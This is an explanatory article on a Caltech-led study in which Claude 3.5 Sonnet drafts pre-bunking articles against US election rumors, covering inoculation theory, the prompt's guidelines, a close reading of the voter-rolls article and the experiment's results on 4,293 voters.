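# The Caltech-led AI tool for pre-bunking election rumors

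## What is pre-bunking, and what did the Caltech-led team publish?

Pre-bunking means warning people about a false claim and answering it before they encounter it. In August 2026, the journal *Royal Society Open Science* published *Towards scalable AI-assisted pre-bunking of election misinformation*, which describes a method for pre-bunking false election rumors with a language model (an AI system that writes text in response to instructions). The model drafts a short article about the rumor from a reusable prompt and a set of trusted facts. The paper is by Mitchell Linegar and R. Michael Alvarez of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Betsy Sinclair of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and Sander van der Linden of the University of Cambridge.

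In a test on 4,293 registered US voters, the AI-written articles reduced belief in the rumors, and a smaller effect remained a week later. The articles also offset a modest part of the drop in voters' confidence in national election administration after they read misinformation, according to the abstract in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*.

Linegar worked on the project as a doctoral student with Alvarez, who co-directs the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project. Linegar has since become a postdoc at WashU, where Sinclair chairs the political science department. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* describes van der Linden, a social psychologist, as a world-renowned expert on pre-bunking, so the team was testing an idea in which one of its members has a long-standing stake. The John Randolph Haynes and Dora Haynes Foundation, which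 funds research on local government in the Los Angeles area, paid for the data collection. Its *Recent Grants* page lists $277,280 to Alvarez in 2024 for a project on election misinformation in southern California. This is almost certainly the grant that funded the data collection, since that project spent the summer of 2024 field-testing rebuttals. The project also included audits of local voting, according to Caltech's *Preventing Election Misinformation* (2024), so the experiment probably used only part of the money.

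### Why corrections often come too late

An election rumor is an unverified or false claim about how officials ran or counted an election, such as the claim that non-citizens voted in huge numbers or that someone hacked the voting machines. Researchers have found little sign of significant fraud in modern US national elections, but Alvarez told Caltech in 2024 that surveys going back to 2006 consistently find that 25 to 35 percent of registered voters think voter fraud is happening. *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, cites a survey in which over a third of registered voters believed that at least one election crime had changed the outcome of a recent election. It also cites the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, whose participants acted on false claims about the 2020 result.

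The usual remedy is debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have heard it. This is almost inherently slow. Alvarez complained in 2024 that reporters want a verdict on an election's integrity the day after the vote, before officials have finished counting.

Casanova and Alvarez (2026), in *Beyond the "Truth"*, collected nearly 15 million posts from Truth Social, the mostly conservative platform that Donald Trump's media company runs. They counted a post as a rumor only if it directly contradicted the facts on a list from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that answers common election myths. They excluded jokes and passing references, which left just under 100,000 posts. Users became more likely to share a rumor with each further exposure to it. This fits the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a false statement as more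 accurate once they have seen it several times. But the evidence is observational, and at least some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone whose feed carries a rumor ten times probably moves among people who believe it and might have shared it anyway. Under either explanation, a correction has more to undo after the tenth exposure than before the first.

Corrections also only partly work on the people they reach, which Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, regard as the larger problem with debunking. People go on relying on a falsehood in their later reasoning even after they have seen the correction, a pattern psychologists call the continued influence of misinformation. An older worry was that corrections backfire by repeating the false claim and so strengthening belief in it. Later research has cast doubt on how often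 that happens, and the team does not rely on it. They argue that an earlier intervention might fill the gap debunking leaves, but they don't suggest giving up on debunking.

### Inoculation theory

The psychology behind pre-bunking is about sixty years old. In the early 1960s, most research on persuasion concerned how to make messages more convincing, but the American psychologist William McGuire wanted to know how to make people harder to sway. His interest followed the Korean War, after which some US prisoners chose to stay with their captors and many people assumed that the captors had brainwashed them. McGuire drew on the example of vaccines, which carry a weakened virus that makes the body produce antibodies without causing the disease. He proposed that presenting a weakened argument against a person's belief, along with its refutation, would prepare that person for the full-strength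 argument later.

His early experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People rarely have to defend a belief like that, so they have had no practice at it.

*Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* describes two main components of an inoculation message, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is the reader's recognition that one of their beliefs is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. Refutational preemption shows the reader the opposing argument and its answer ahead of time, which gives them material for that defense. More threat does not automatically produce more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* says that threat may work as a threshold, so that a message needs enough to trigger the reader's defenses but gains little from adding more.

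The Caltech-led team's pre-bunks are short articles with a fixed order. Each begins with a forewarning that someone may try to mislead the reader, then gives a weakened dose, which is a brief and exaggerated version of the rumor. A refutation follows immediately, with the facts and an explanation of how the claim misleads. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* summarizes an earlier experiment on climate change that used much the same approach. The researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the climate, gave them facts and counter-arguments, and only then showed them the misinformation. The inoculation protected participants only partially, though the vaccine comparison can suggest something closer to immunity.

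Vaccines are given to healthy people, and McGuire's theory likewise assumed readers whose starting belief was accurate, but pre-bunks often reach people who have already seen the rumor. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* lists the theory's assumption as a serious limitation when a topic is controversial or a rumor is already widespread, both of which apply to election fraud. In the 2024 experiment, about 44 percent of participants leaned toward believing their assigned rumor before they had read anything. For them, a pre-bunk was more like a treatment than a vaccine. Psychologists call this therapeutic inoculation, and in their first preprint Linegar and colleagues cite studies in which it helped. They thought it would matter most for Republicans and believers in other conspiracy theories, who were more likely to have seen the rumors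 already.

### Answering a claim or teaching a technique

Some pre-bunks rebut a single claim, and others teach readers to recognize a type of manipulation in any story. Alvarez calls the first topic rebuttal and the second technique rebuttal. For a story about dead people voting, a topic rebuttal would give the number of such votes investigators found. A technique rebuttal would explain how the story misleads, perhaps by selecting a few odd records out of millions or relying on a fake expert.

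Much of the recent work on inoculation teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes Bad News, an online game designed by van der Linden and the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek, in which players take the role of a misinformation producer and learn six common strategies. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, studied three short videos on scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking facts out of context. The campaign behind those videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections.

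One video that teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques can prepare them for claims that nobody has made up yet. But a viewer who has learned to recognize scapegoating still does not know whether a particular county's voting machines failed. A topic rebuttal can settle that, but only for one rumor at a time. The two approaches overlap, because McGuire and later researchers found that inoculation can also help people resist arguments that the message never mentioned. The Caltech-led team's articles are mostly topic rebuttals. Each one answers a specific rumor, but the team also prompts the model to point out common tactics such as appeals to emotion.

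### The shortage of experts

Answering specific claims means that somebody has to write a new pre-bunk for every rumor. Before the 2022 midterm elections, people were doing this by hand. Officials in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and in two counties elsewhere were posting infographics that urged people to think critically about what they shared, LAist reported. The FBI and CISA had announced that cyberattacks were unlikely to disrupt voting, and Twitter was preparing reminders that final results might not come on election day. Messages like these suit predictable rumors, since slow counts cause suspicion in every election cycle, but a story about a software error in one Michigan county can't be predicted in the same way.

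Writing a pre-bunk is also delicate because the false claim has to be clear enough for readers to recognize later, but not persuasive enough to convince them. Linegar told Caltech that a human expert has traditionally done this for each new rumor. The weakened version of the claim must also resemble the misinformation people will see, which, according to the 2024 preprint, "required a deft, human, touch." *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, a set of 2025 conference slides by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, calls rebutting false allegations individually "costly and slow."

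Sinclair complains that AI has made fiction cheap to produce while verified information remains expensive. The team set out to change that by having an expert work on the prompt once, then leaving the language model to write the article for each new rumor.

### From experiment to publication

The polling company YouGov ran the first wave of the survey experiment on August 7–14, 2024, and questioned the same people again on August 21–26, a little over two months before the presidential election. The team posted its first preprint, a paper released before journal publication, in October 2024. From late October to mid-November, it ran a second experiment comparing articles with a chatbot, and reported the results in a separate paper dated July 14, 2026.

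Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) substantially revised their first preprint in June 2025. In the new version, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, they compared their template to the mRNA platforms that vaccine makers can use to target a new virus quickly. They also put more emphasis on whether articles written entirely by AI work as well as those a person has reviewed. The journal version, published in August 2026, had a third title and no mRNA comparison in its abstract. By then the model that wrote the articles, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was several generations old.

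Caltech announced the paper on August 27, 2026, and WashU on October 14, about three weeks before that year's midterm elections. The two announcements disagree about what participants read first. Caltech wrote that they read the misinformation before the pre-bunk, which would have made the study a test of debunking. WashU's announcement, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), correctly puts the pre-bunk first.

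### How to read the experiment

The study is a randomized experiment, so chance alone decided who read a pre-bunk. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the researchers had instead compared voters who like to read fact-checks with voters who avoid them, any difference in belief might have come from existing differences between those voters. In the team's 2025 slides, average belief in the assigned rumor before any reading was 4.85 on a 0-to-10 scale among the 2,165 people who were about to get a pre-bunk and 4.89 among the 2,128 who were not. Because the groups started so close, a clear gap afterwards is good evidence that the pre-bunk caused it.

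Those 2,128 people are the control group. They read an AI-written article about remote work and city planning, and then, like everyone else, an article promoting their assigned rumor. The researchers needed this group because the misinformation article also changes beliefs, so comparing beliefs only before and after would have mixed its harm with the benefit of the pre-bunk. The treatment effect is the estimated average difference the pre-bunk made compared with the control group.

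To create the control article, the researchers gave the model one of the pre-bunks and asked for a similar article on remote work. Like a pre-bunk, the result presents sensational claims, in this case about emptying downtowns, corrects them, and tells readers to be wary of exaggerated stories. If some of that general advice carried over to election rumors, the treatment effect slightly understates what a pre-bunk does compared with reading nothing.

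Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses in a public archive in advance. A survey like this one has dozens of questions, and with enough questions, some answer will shift by chance. A researcher who chose the hypothesis afterwards could present that shift as the finding. The team preregistered two predictions about the effects of a pre-bunk, that it would lower belief in the rumor and that it would raise confidence that votes will be counted accurately, and a third about election facts and rumors more generally. Where the plan's text conflicted with the attached questionnaires, Linegar and colleagues followed the questionnaires, which contain the exact wording of the confidence questions.

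A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For example, the team checked who came back for the second survey a week later, because the comparison would be unfair if the pre-bunk had driven some people away. Readers of the pre-bunk were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return than the control group, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 1.5 points less likely to 3.3 points more likely. Zero is well within that range, so the check gives no sign of a problem. People aged 65 and over, however, were 11.1 points more likely to return than people under 30, with a standard error of 2.1 points. That estimate is more than five standard errors from zero, too far for chance to be a sensible explanation. Researchers call such a result statistically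 significant, which does not mean that the effect is large enough to matter.

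## How does the tool write a pre-bunking article?

The tool consists almost entirely of a prompt that the researchers wrote for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the model as Anthropic supplied it, although Caltech's announcement refers to "the model developed by the team," which could suggest that they trained their own. For each rumor, a program filled in a few blanks in the prompt, and Claude returned an article of a few hundred words. Linegar and colleagues published the prompt, lightly edited for clarity, and all five pre-bunks with their June 2025 preprint, so readers can compare the instructions with the resulting articles.

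### What the model receives

The prompt opens with a background note that explains inoculation and lists the three parts of a pre-bunk. Most of the note, though, is reassurance that the project is safe and worthwhile. For example, it states that a refutation immediately follows every false claim and that the project doesn't promote any political viewpoint. This reassurance is probably meant to make the model less likely to refuse. AI companies train their models to turn down requests for election misinformation, and a request for a "short, fabricated news article" about voter fraud looks just like one.

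The team then describes the task. It gives the model a one-sentence rumor and an article promoting it, and asks for a pre-bunk that matches a finished example in style and organization. The article comes from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and the researchers shortened it to two or three minutes' reading.

Claude wrote each pre-bunk with a copy of the article it was meant to counter, the same Breitbart piece that participants read right afterward. An election official would rarely have the exact article in advance, and would at best have an early version of the rumor and a guess about how it might change.

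The finished example shows the model what a good pre-bunk looks like, which is hard to convey through rules alone. Linegar and colleagues cite language models' ability "to mimic examples" as one reason for using them. The example was almost certainly the article on voter fraud, since voter fraud was the only rumor the team worked on by hand.

The model also receives facts from CISA's "Rumor vs. Reality" page, which is no longer online. These facts are more reliable than what the model learned in training. But the prompt contains no instruction to use only these facts, and the finished articles include details that probably came from elsewhere.

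The model uses all this to write a forewarning, a weakened dose of the rumor and a refutation, in that order. In the prompt, "prebunk" means only the refutation, although most people use the word for the whole article.

### How the team refined the prompt

The researchers developed the prompt using a single rumor, that widespread voter fraud had changed election results. They gave Claude the Breitbart article, the CISA facts and a first version of the instructions, and it returned a draft. People experienced in writing pre-bunks reviewed the draft. When they found a problem, the researchers changed the prompt and generated a new article. They repeated this until a draft needed no further edits, then used the final prompt unchanged for all five rumors.

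Editing the draft directly would have been quicker but would have improved only one article, while a better instruction can be reused for every later rumor. People still have to notice each new rumor, find an article that promotes it and choose the facts. According to the abstract of the published paper, which WashU reproduced, the method can "substantially" reduce the human effort per rumor.

It is slightly unclear whether the researchers edited the drafts themselves. The preprint describes edits only to the prompt, but the task description refers the model to "the final edited version" of the example, so somebody may have edited the example by hand before it became the pattern for the other articles. If so, people contributed some of the writing as well as the instructions. This wouldn't matter much for how the tool works, since a user today would start with the finished example either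 way.

The hardest part was producing the weakened dose of the rumor. Linegar told Caltech that it took many attempts to get the model to condense and weaken the claims "without repeating them verbatim." The model is asked to shorten a persuasive article, and the simplest way to do that is to copy the article's best lines. A pre-bunk that did so would deliver the rumor at nearly full strength, perhaps to someone who had never heard it.

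After fixing the prompt, the team applied it to four more rumors. The first is that ineligible people fill the voter rolls, the official lists of registered voters. The second is that hackers changed the results without detection. The third is that the "blue shift," in which Democrats gain ground as officials count more ballots after election night, is a sign of fraud. The fourth is that certain voting methods or machines are insecure or helped people commit fraud.

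Linegar and colleagues describe these as rumors "previously unseen by the AI." Nobody had adjusted the prompt to suit them, but they weren't new to Claude. The Breitbart articles mostly concern the 2020 election, and fact-checkers had spent years answering the same claims by the time Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its training data almost certainly included many of those answers. A new rumor about a county that rarely makes the news would be a harder test, because the model would have little information beyond the facts the user supplied.

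The prompt is not specific to Claude. For their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues used the same prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The new articles covered claims about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, and about dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls. This is some evidence that users could switch to a newer model without rewriting the prompt, though the sample is small, with only two of the original five subjects.

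### The rules and the reasons for them

The first of the seven guidelines in the task description limits the weakened dose to two or three sentences and puts the refutation immediately after it. According to the background note, this keeps readers from coming away with an unanswered false claim. The limit also keeps the article balanced, since a long dose would start to turn it into a misinformation article.

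The model's second guideline is to use general language in the dose and leave out specific names, places and exact numbers. The team says a general dose applies more broadly. Someone who has read about odd birth dates in an unnamed state might recognize the same story about New Jersey or Georgia, whereas a dose about New Jersey might seem to concern only that state. The guideline also has an ethical reason, because the team promises in the background note to avoid spreading actual misinformation or targeting individuals, and a dose that names no one is less likely to defame anyone.

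The third guideline asks for emotional language and exaggerated claims. The team weakens the rumor by making it easier to refute rather than milder, and an overblown claim is usually easier to refute than a careful one. Exaggeration also makes the claim easier to recognize as false, which lowers the risk of persuading somebody by accident. Real misinformation often uses emotional language, so including it gives readers some practice at noticing it.

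The team asks the model to switch to plain, factual language for the refutation and to put any statistics in proportion by showing how small any real discrepancies are compared with the total number of votes. Many election rumors start with a number that is correct but sounds alarming without context. For example, if a rumor correctly claims that two thousand voter registrations have impossible birth dates, it is better to give the total number of registrations than to deny the claim.

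Under two more guidelines, the refutation should discuss common tactics, such as appeals to emotion, complicated-sounding analyses and grainy videos presented as evidence, and should stress that actual fraud is rare and that elections have several safeguards. The final guideline is to encourage readers to think critically and check facts, which might help them with rumors the article doesn't cover.

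Under the guidelines, the model is supposed to say that fraud is rare and that any discrepancies are small, whatever the rumor. This fits the evidence on the five rumors in the experiment, but the prompt has no instruction to consider whether a claim might be true or to say that a report is partly right. If an official entered an accurate report of a serious counting error, the instructions would push the model toward explaining it away. The person who chooses the rumor therefore has to know already that it is false.

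The task description ends with a reminder that the goal is to prepare readers for manipulation tactics, "not to focus on specific events or claims." The articles are still mostly topic rebuttals. This is probably better, because a reader who wants to know why a voter appears to be 124 years old needs an explanation of the records.

### The voter-rolls article, part by part

The Breitbart article on voter rolls uses data from New Jersey. The Public Interest Legal Foundation, which was suing the state over access to its records, found 2,398 registered voters with birth dates that would make them 105 or older, and 8,239 duplicate registrations, including one person who appeared six times. The tone is fairly restrained. The foundation's researchers say only that the old registrations "deserve closer examination," and the article leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.

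Claude's pre-bunk runs to about 380 words, which takes around a minute and a half to read. It starts with a two-sentence forewarning that politically motivated people often spread false information about elections, and that an informed citizen may come across such claims, especially around election time. The same two sentences open all five articles word for word and don't mention voter rolls, so the forewarning is more a standard label than a message about the rumor. It is also the part with the least certain value. Scientific American describes an experiment by another team in which pre-bunks worked better without a forewarning about conspiracy theories.

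The weakened dose comes next, in three sentences. It describes an imaginary "shocking" news report that more than 10,000 voters in "Midwest State" are at least 150 years old, with some birth dates from around the time of the Civil War. According to the report, officials are hiding the records to cover up massive fraud, and millions of votes from dead or made-up people have swung recent elections.

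This version changes almost every detail of the original Breitbart piece. New Jersey becomes an unnamed state in another part of the country, 105 years becomes 150, and the number of suspicious voters roughly quadruples. A dispute over access to records becomes a deliberate cover-up, and the claim about swinging elections is new. The reader still learns the rumor's basic claim, that odd entries on a voter roll prove fraud.

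However, an exaggeration can resemble a rumor that people really spread. One of the rumors Linegar and colleagues chose for their second experiment was that officials were covering up the existence of voters over 150 years old. The first experiment had used this claim as the harmless version.

The refutation begins by calling the claims "entirely false and misleading" and then makes three points. The first is that many registration systems enter a placeholder, such as January 1, 1900, when they don't have a voter's exact birth date. A voter with that date would have appeared to be 124 in August 2024, but the entry means only that the exact birth date is missing. This point is the most useful part of the article because it gives an innocent explanation for records that people find suspicious. It fits the Breitbart claim about people over 105 better than it fits the dose, since someone listed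 as born in 1900 wouldn't appear to be 150.

The second point is that the odd records are a small share of registrations. If a state has 5 million registered voters and 2,000 of them have unusually old birth dates, those records make up 2,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 0.04 percent, which the article calls far too small to affect an election significantly. Both numbers are hypothetical, though 2,000 is close to the New Jersey figure. With the 10,000 voters from the dose, the share would be 0.2 percent, which is still small.

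The percentage is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because candidates sometimes win by a few hundred votes. A small share of registrations could matter in a close race if every one of them stood for a fraudulent vote. The stronger argument is that a wrong birth date on a list doesn't show that anyone voted illegally, or even voted at all. The article does say that placeholder dates are no sign of fraud, and near the end it says the same of occasional errors in the rolls.

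The third point is list maintenance, the routine work of keeping the rolls up to date. Officials remove voters who have died, update addresses and sort out duplicate registrations. The article adds that they do this carefully to avoid removing eligible voters. This helps explain why some errors remain at any given time, since immediately deleting every suspicious record would leave some eligible voters off the rolls on election day.

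The article ends by advising the reader to check whether a story compares its numbers with the total number of registered voters, whether it quotes election officials or nonpartisan experts, whether it uses emotional phrases such as "massive fraud" or "deliberate cover-up", and who benefits from spreading doubt about the election. The emotional phrases closely match the wording of the dose, so the reader has just seen an example of what to watch for.

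These checks would give mixed results on the Breitbart article. The first two would work well, because the article doesn't mention how many registered voters New Jersey has and quotes nobody except the foundation. The check for emotional language would be much less useful, because the article relies on exact figures and sounds like an ordinary news report. A reader who has learned to associate false stories with shocking language might even trust it more. The pre-bunk would also fail its own check on sources, because it doesn't quote or name any official or expert.

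The pre-bunk doesn't address some of the Breitbart article's claims. The article reports that nearly 250 counties nationwide have more registered voters than eligible citizens, and that nearly three million people are registered in more than one state. List maintenance partly explains these figures, since people who move often stay on their old list for a while, but the pre-bunk doesn't connect the two. It also doesn't address Breitbart's claim that Illinois improperly registered nearly 580 non-citizens.

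### Where the articles depart from the rules

The voter-rolls article follows the instructions most closely of the five that Linegar and colleagues published. It is the only one whose weakened dose stays within three sentences. The table below compares the articles in order of dose length.

| Rumor | Weakened dose | Sentences in the dose | Main points of the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | Over 10,000 voters in an unnamed state are at least 150 years old | 3 | Placeholder dates, the small share of odd records, list maintenance |
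| Voting machines | An insider reveals that a company's software secretly switched votes | 4 | Hand recounts confirmed the machine counts, and local officials run elections |
| Hacking | An insider watched foreign hackers change votes during an election | 5 | Officials test the machines, and large-scale tampering would leave evidence |
| Blue shift | Over 500,000 votes for one candidate arrive at 3 a.m. | 5 | Mail ballots lean Democratic in some areas, and both parties observe the count |
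| Voter fraud | A company called Cyber Ninjas reports suspicious mail ballots in Arizona | 6 | The company's own recount confirmed Biden's win |

The voter-fraud article also breaks the rule about names and exact numbers. Its dose names Cyber Ninjas, the company that Republicans in the Arizona Senate hired to review the 2020 ballots in Maricopa County. It also names the company's chief executive and quotes his claim that 74,243 mail-in ballots had no clear record of being sent out. The prompt asks for an invented news story, but this review really happened. The dose also contains many criticisms of the company, such as its lack of experience in auditing elections, so readers learn to distrust the source before they reach the refutation.

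None of these details come from the Breitbart article that Claude received, which reports on a hearing in Arizona in November 2020, before the company's review began. They could have come from the model's memory or from one of the researchers. The experts must have read the names and accepted them, because the team developed the prompt on this rumor and says it finished only when the article needed no further edits. Perhaps the experts thought a real case justified an exception, or perhaps they added the rule later with the other rumors in mind.

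Because the dose in the exception concerns a real review, the refutation can cite the actual result, in which the hand recount gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer. Evidence from the claimant's own count is hard to beat as an answer to a claim of fraud, and an article about a made-up state couldn't include it, though this article then gets the percentage wrong by a factor of ten. But the article prepares readers mainly for one story about one county, and it puts a named person at the center of the false claim, despite the commitment in the background note to avoid this.

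If this article was the finished example, the model followed the written guideline against names in the doses of the other four articles, even though the example was full of them. It copied the example's overall structure and forewarning. The length limit had less influence, possibly because the example's dose was long.

Exaggerated doses are easier to refute, but they can also leave readers to deal with the more plausible claim alone. The Breitbart article on hacking makes a fairly technical argument about machines that print a voter's choices as both text and a bar code. The scanner counts the bar code, which people can't read, so a hacker could in theory change it without changing the text. Claude turned this into a story about a whistleblower who saw foreign hackers switch thousands of votes with a click. The refutation mentions that audits after the election would reveal large-scale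 tampering, which answers part of the original worry, but it leaves out the bar codes.

In the blue-shift article's dose, "patriot watchdog groups" demand action to "stop the steal," the slogan of Trump's supporters after the 2020 election. The background note contains a promise to be nonpartisan, but a Republican reader could reasonably take this line as mockery. The model probably wrote it because it was following an instruction to imitate real misinformation, and the most recognizable examples from 2020 came from one side.

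The team also promises in the background note to label its invented examples as fabricated. None of the five articles quite does this. They introduce each example as something the reader "might come across", then call the claims false, misleading or baseless. A careful reader will understand that the claims are wrong, but may still believe that a news outlet published the story about 150-year-old voters.

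### The public demonstration

The team has put a public version of the tool on a website called ElectionBot. The user supplies trusted factual material, and the site drafts a pre-bunking article from it. Caltech says election officials and other trusted communicators can use it when they see a rumor beginning to spread. An official could, for example, supply a county's own explanation of why its mail ballots take longer to count. Such material would suit local rumors better than a national list of facts, which can't cover every county's procedures.

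Caltech's announcement doesn't name the language model behind the site. If it is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drafts might differ noticeably from the articles in the experiment. The site's purpose has also changed. In their February 2025 slides, Linegar and colleagues invited the audience to try their chatbot there, which discusses election rumors with the user instead of writing an article.

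## How was it tested, and did it weaken belief in the rumors?

The pre-bunks weakened belief in the rumors, mostly in the short term. Just after reading an article that promoted a rumor, people who had first read a pre-bunk rated their belief in the rumor about half a point lower on a 0-to-10 scale than the control group did. At least a week later, the difference had shrunk to about a sixth of a point.

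The detailed figures here come from the June 2025 preprint and the team's February 2025 slides. The journal version appears to have the same main result. Savat reports the same rise in the control group's belief, and the abstract that WashU reproduced describes the later effect as "persisting, though attenuated."

### The participants

YouGov drew the 4,293 participants from its panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It chose them to resemble US registered voters, then weighted their answers so that people from groups underrepresented in the sample counted for more. The weights took account of gender, age, race, education, party and how people had voted in 2020 and 2022. Past votes mattered because a sample with too few Trump voters would have made the rumors look less widely believed than they are.

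The weights did not account for interest in politics. About 55 percent of participants said they pay attention to politics most of the time, and people who volunteer for surveys probably read articles about elections more carefully than the average voter. Both groups came from the same panel, so this doesn't make the comparison between them unfair, but the pre-bunk might have less effect on people who would only skim it.

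YouGov surveyed 3,520 of the participants again, or 82 percent. The team describes this follow-up as one week later, but the first survey ran August 7–14 and the second ran August 21–26, so the gap could be anywhere from 7 to 19 days. For most people it was probably closer to two weeks than one, which makes the lasting effect slightly more impressive than the team's description suggests.

### What they read and answered

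Everyone first rated how much they believed each of the five rumors and five true facts about elections, and how confident they were that officials would count the votes accurately. They also answered questions about populism and conspiracy theories, and took an eight-point test of how well they could tell real news from false.

The survey then randomly assigned each person one of the five rumors. It also randomly assigned them to read either the pre-bunk for that rumor or the control article on remote work. This produced ten groups of 403 to 458 people.

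Next, everyone read the Breitbart article about their rumor. The article on voting machines was about a real error in Antrim County, Michigan, where the 2020 count at first gave Democrats thousands of votes meant for Republicans. Officials corrected the result, but the article added that 28 states used the same company's software. The blue-shift article was an interview with Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, about reports that large batches of votes had gone entirely to Joe Biden.

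Finally, participants rated their assigned rumor again, along with their confidence in the count. The follow-up survey repeated these questions but didn't include another article.

### The effect right after reading

In the control group, which received no warning, average belief in the assigned rumor rose from 4.89 to 5.32 after participants read a persuasive article containing misinformation. In the pre-bunk group, which read the same article, average belief fell very slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78.

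The simplest estimate of the treatment effect is the change in the pre-bunk group minus the change in the control group:

(4.78 − 4.85) − (5.32 − 4.89) = −0.07 − 0.43 = −0.50

The team's main estimate is that pre-bunking lowered belief in the rumors by 0.551 points, with a standard error of 0.066. It comes from a regression, a statistical model used here to predict each person's final belief from their starting belief, which article they read and 12 other characteristics, such as age, party and attitude to conspiracy theories. Many of these characteristics affect how strongly people believe election rumors, so accounting for them reduces unexplained variation and makes the estimate more precise. The adjustment changed the estimate little, as expected in a randomized experiment. The true reduction is probably between 0.42 and 0.68 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

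An average difference of half a point could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. The team also reported how many participants rated their rumor above 5, meaning they leaned toward believing it. This share rose from 44.2 to 48.8 percent in the control group and fell from 44.6 to 43.3 percent in the pre-bunk group. So for every hundred people who read the misinformation, five or six fewer leaned toward believing it straight afterward if they had received a pre-bunk.

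That is a useful result for an article that takes a minute or two to read, but it left most beliefs unchanged. Before reading anything, Republicans in the pre-bunk group rated their rumors 4.6 points higher than Democrats did, a gap about eight times the treatment effect. The pre-bunk was much better at keeping people from becoming more convinced than at persuading those who were already convinced.

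### A mislabeled statistic

Readers of the preprint could easily overestimate these changes. Its graphs show a figure marked "SD" beside each group's average. SD normally stands for standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The figure is 0.09 for both groups as a whole, which would mean that almost everyone gave the same answer. That is impossible, because Democrats averaged about 2.6 and Republicans about 7.3.

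The figure is almost certainly a standard error. This matters because the preprint describes the control group's increase as "around 4 SD." An effect of four standard deviations would be far larger than a short article could plausibly produce. An increase of four standard errors is only unlikely to be due to chance, which can be true of even a small change when a group has more than 2,000 people.

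Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation, is a better guide to the size of the effect. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The team reports a d of −0.23 right after reading and −0.07 at the follow-up.

Even these values might slightly overstate the effect. A difference of about half a point gives a d of −0.23 only if the standard deviation is a little over 2 points. But the standard errors and group sizes imply that people's beliefs at any one time had a standard deviation of at least 3 points. The team probably used the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is reasonable but gives a larger effect size. Using the standard deviation of the beliefs themselves would put d closer to −0.15.

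### What remained at the follow-up

By the follow-up, the treatment effect had fallen to −0.167 (standard error 0.071), about 30 percent of the original effect. It was still statistically significant, but only just, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.31 points. The share of people above 5 was 43.4 percent in the control group and 42.3 percent in the pre-bunk group, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The 0-to-10 ratings are more sensitive because they also reflect changes that don't cross 5, such as from 9 to 8 or from 3 to 2.

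The gap between the two groups had narrowed by 70 percent at the follow-up, mostly because the control group's belief in the rumors returned to normal. Among the people who returned, the control group's average belief was 4.82 before the experiment and 4.87 at the follow-up, so almost all of the increase in belief caused by the misinformation article had disappeared without any correction. The pre-bunk group's average went from 4.80 to 4.70, which was still slightly below its starting point.

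How much protection survived depends on how a pre-bunk works. If it lowers belief by some amount but leaves readers just as open to the misinformation as anyone else, the article would have raised belief in the pre-bunk group by 0.43 points right after reading, as it did in the control group. The pre-bunk must then have lowered belief by 0.50 points to produce the small overall fall. By the follow-up, the same calculation gives a reduction of only 0.15 points, which would mean that most of the benefit had faded.

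Suppose instead that the pre-bunk makes readers immune to the article, as the vaccine comparison implies. Then the misinformation never affected the pre-bunk group, and the only change to explain is that the group's belief fell below its starting point, by 0.07 points at first and 0.10 later. On this account, the pre-bunk's protection didn't fade, and the treatment effect shrank only because the control group recovered from the misinformation.

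The truth is probably somewhere in between, but this experiment can't show where. The team could have tested this by giving people a second misinformation article at the follow-up. If the pre-bunk group had resisted it better than the control group, that would have been direct evidence of lasting resistance. The experiment shows only that a small difference in belief lasted for a week or more.

The control group drifted back toward its earlier opinions, which is mildly good news about misinformation, at least when people read only one article. Outside an experiment, rumors tend to recur, and someone who sees a claim about dead voters every few days has less time to return to their earlier opinion. A pre-bunk would be more useful than these figures suggest if it still worked on the tenth exposure, and less useful if it worked only on the first.

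### Differences between the rumors

The overall average combines five quite different results. The table gives the share of participants who rated their assigned rumor above 5 before reading, right after reading and at the follow-up.

| Rumor | Control group | Pre-bunk group |
|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | 42.1% → 52.2% → 43.7% | 44.2% → 45.4% → 39.6% |
| Hacking | 40.6% → 46.6% → 40.6% | 45.4% → 40.0% → 43.1% |
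| Voter fraud | 47.8% → 52.0% → 47.4% | 43.9% → 42.9% → 41.7% |
| Voting machines | 43.7% → 45.1% → 43.2% | 45.2% → 41.5% → 44.3% |
| Blue shift | 46.9% → 48.0% → 42.2% | 44.3% → 46.1% → 43.1% |

Each group had a little over 400 people, so each of these shares has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

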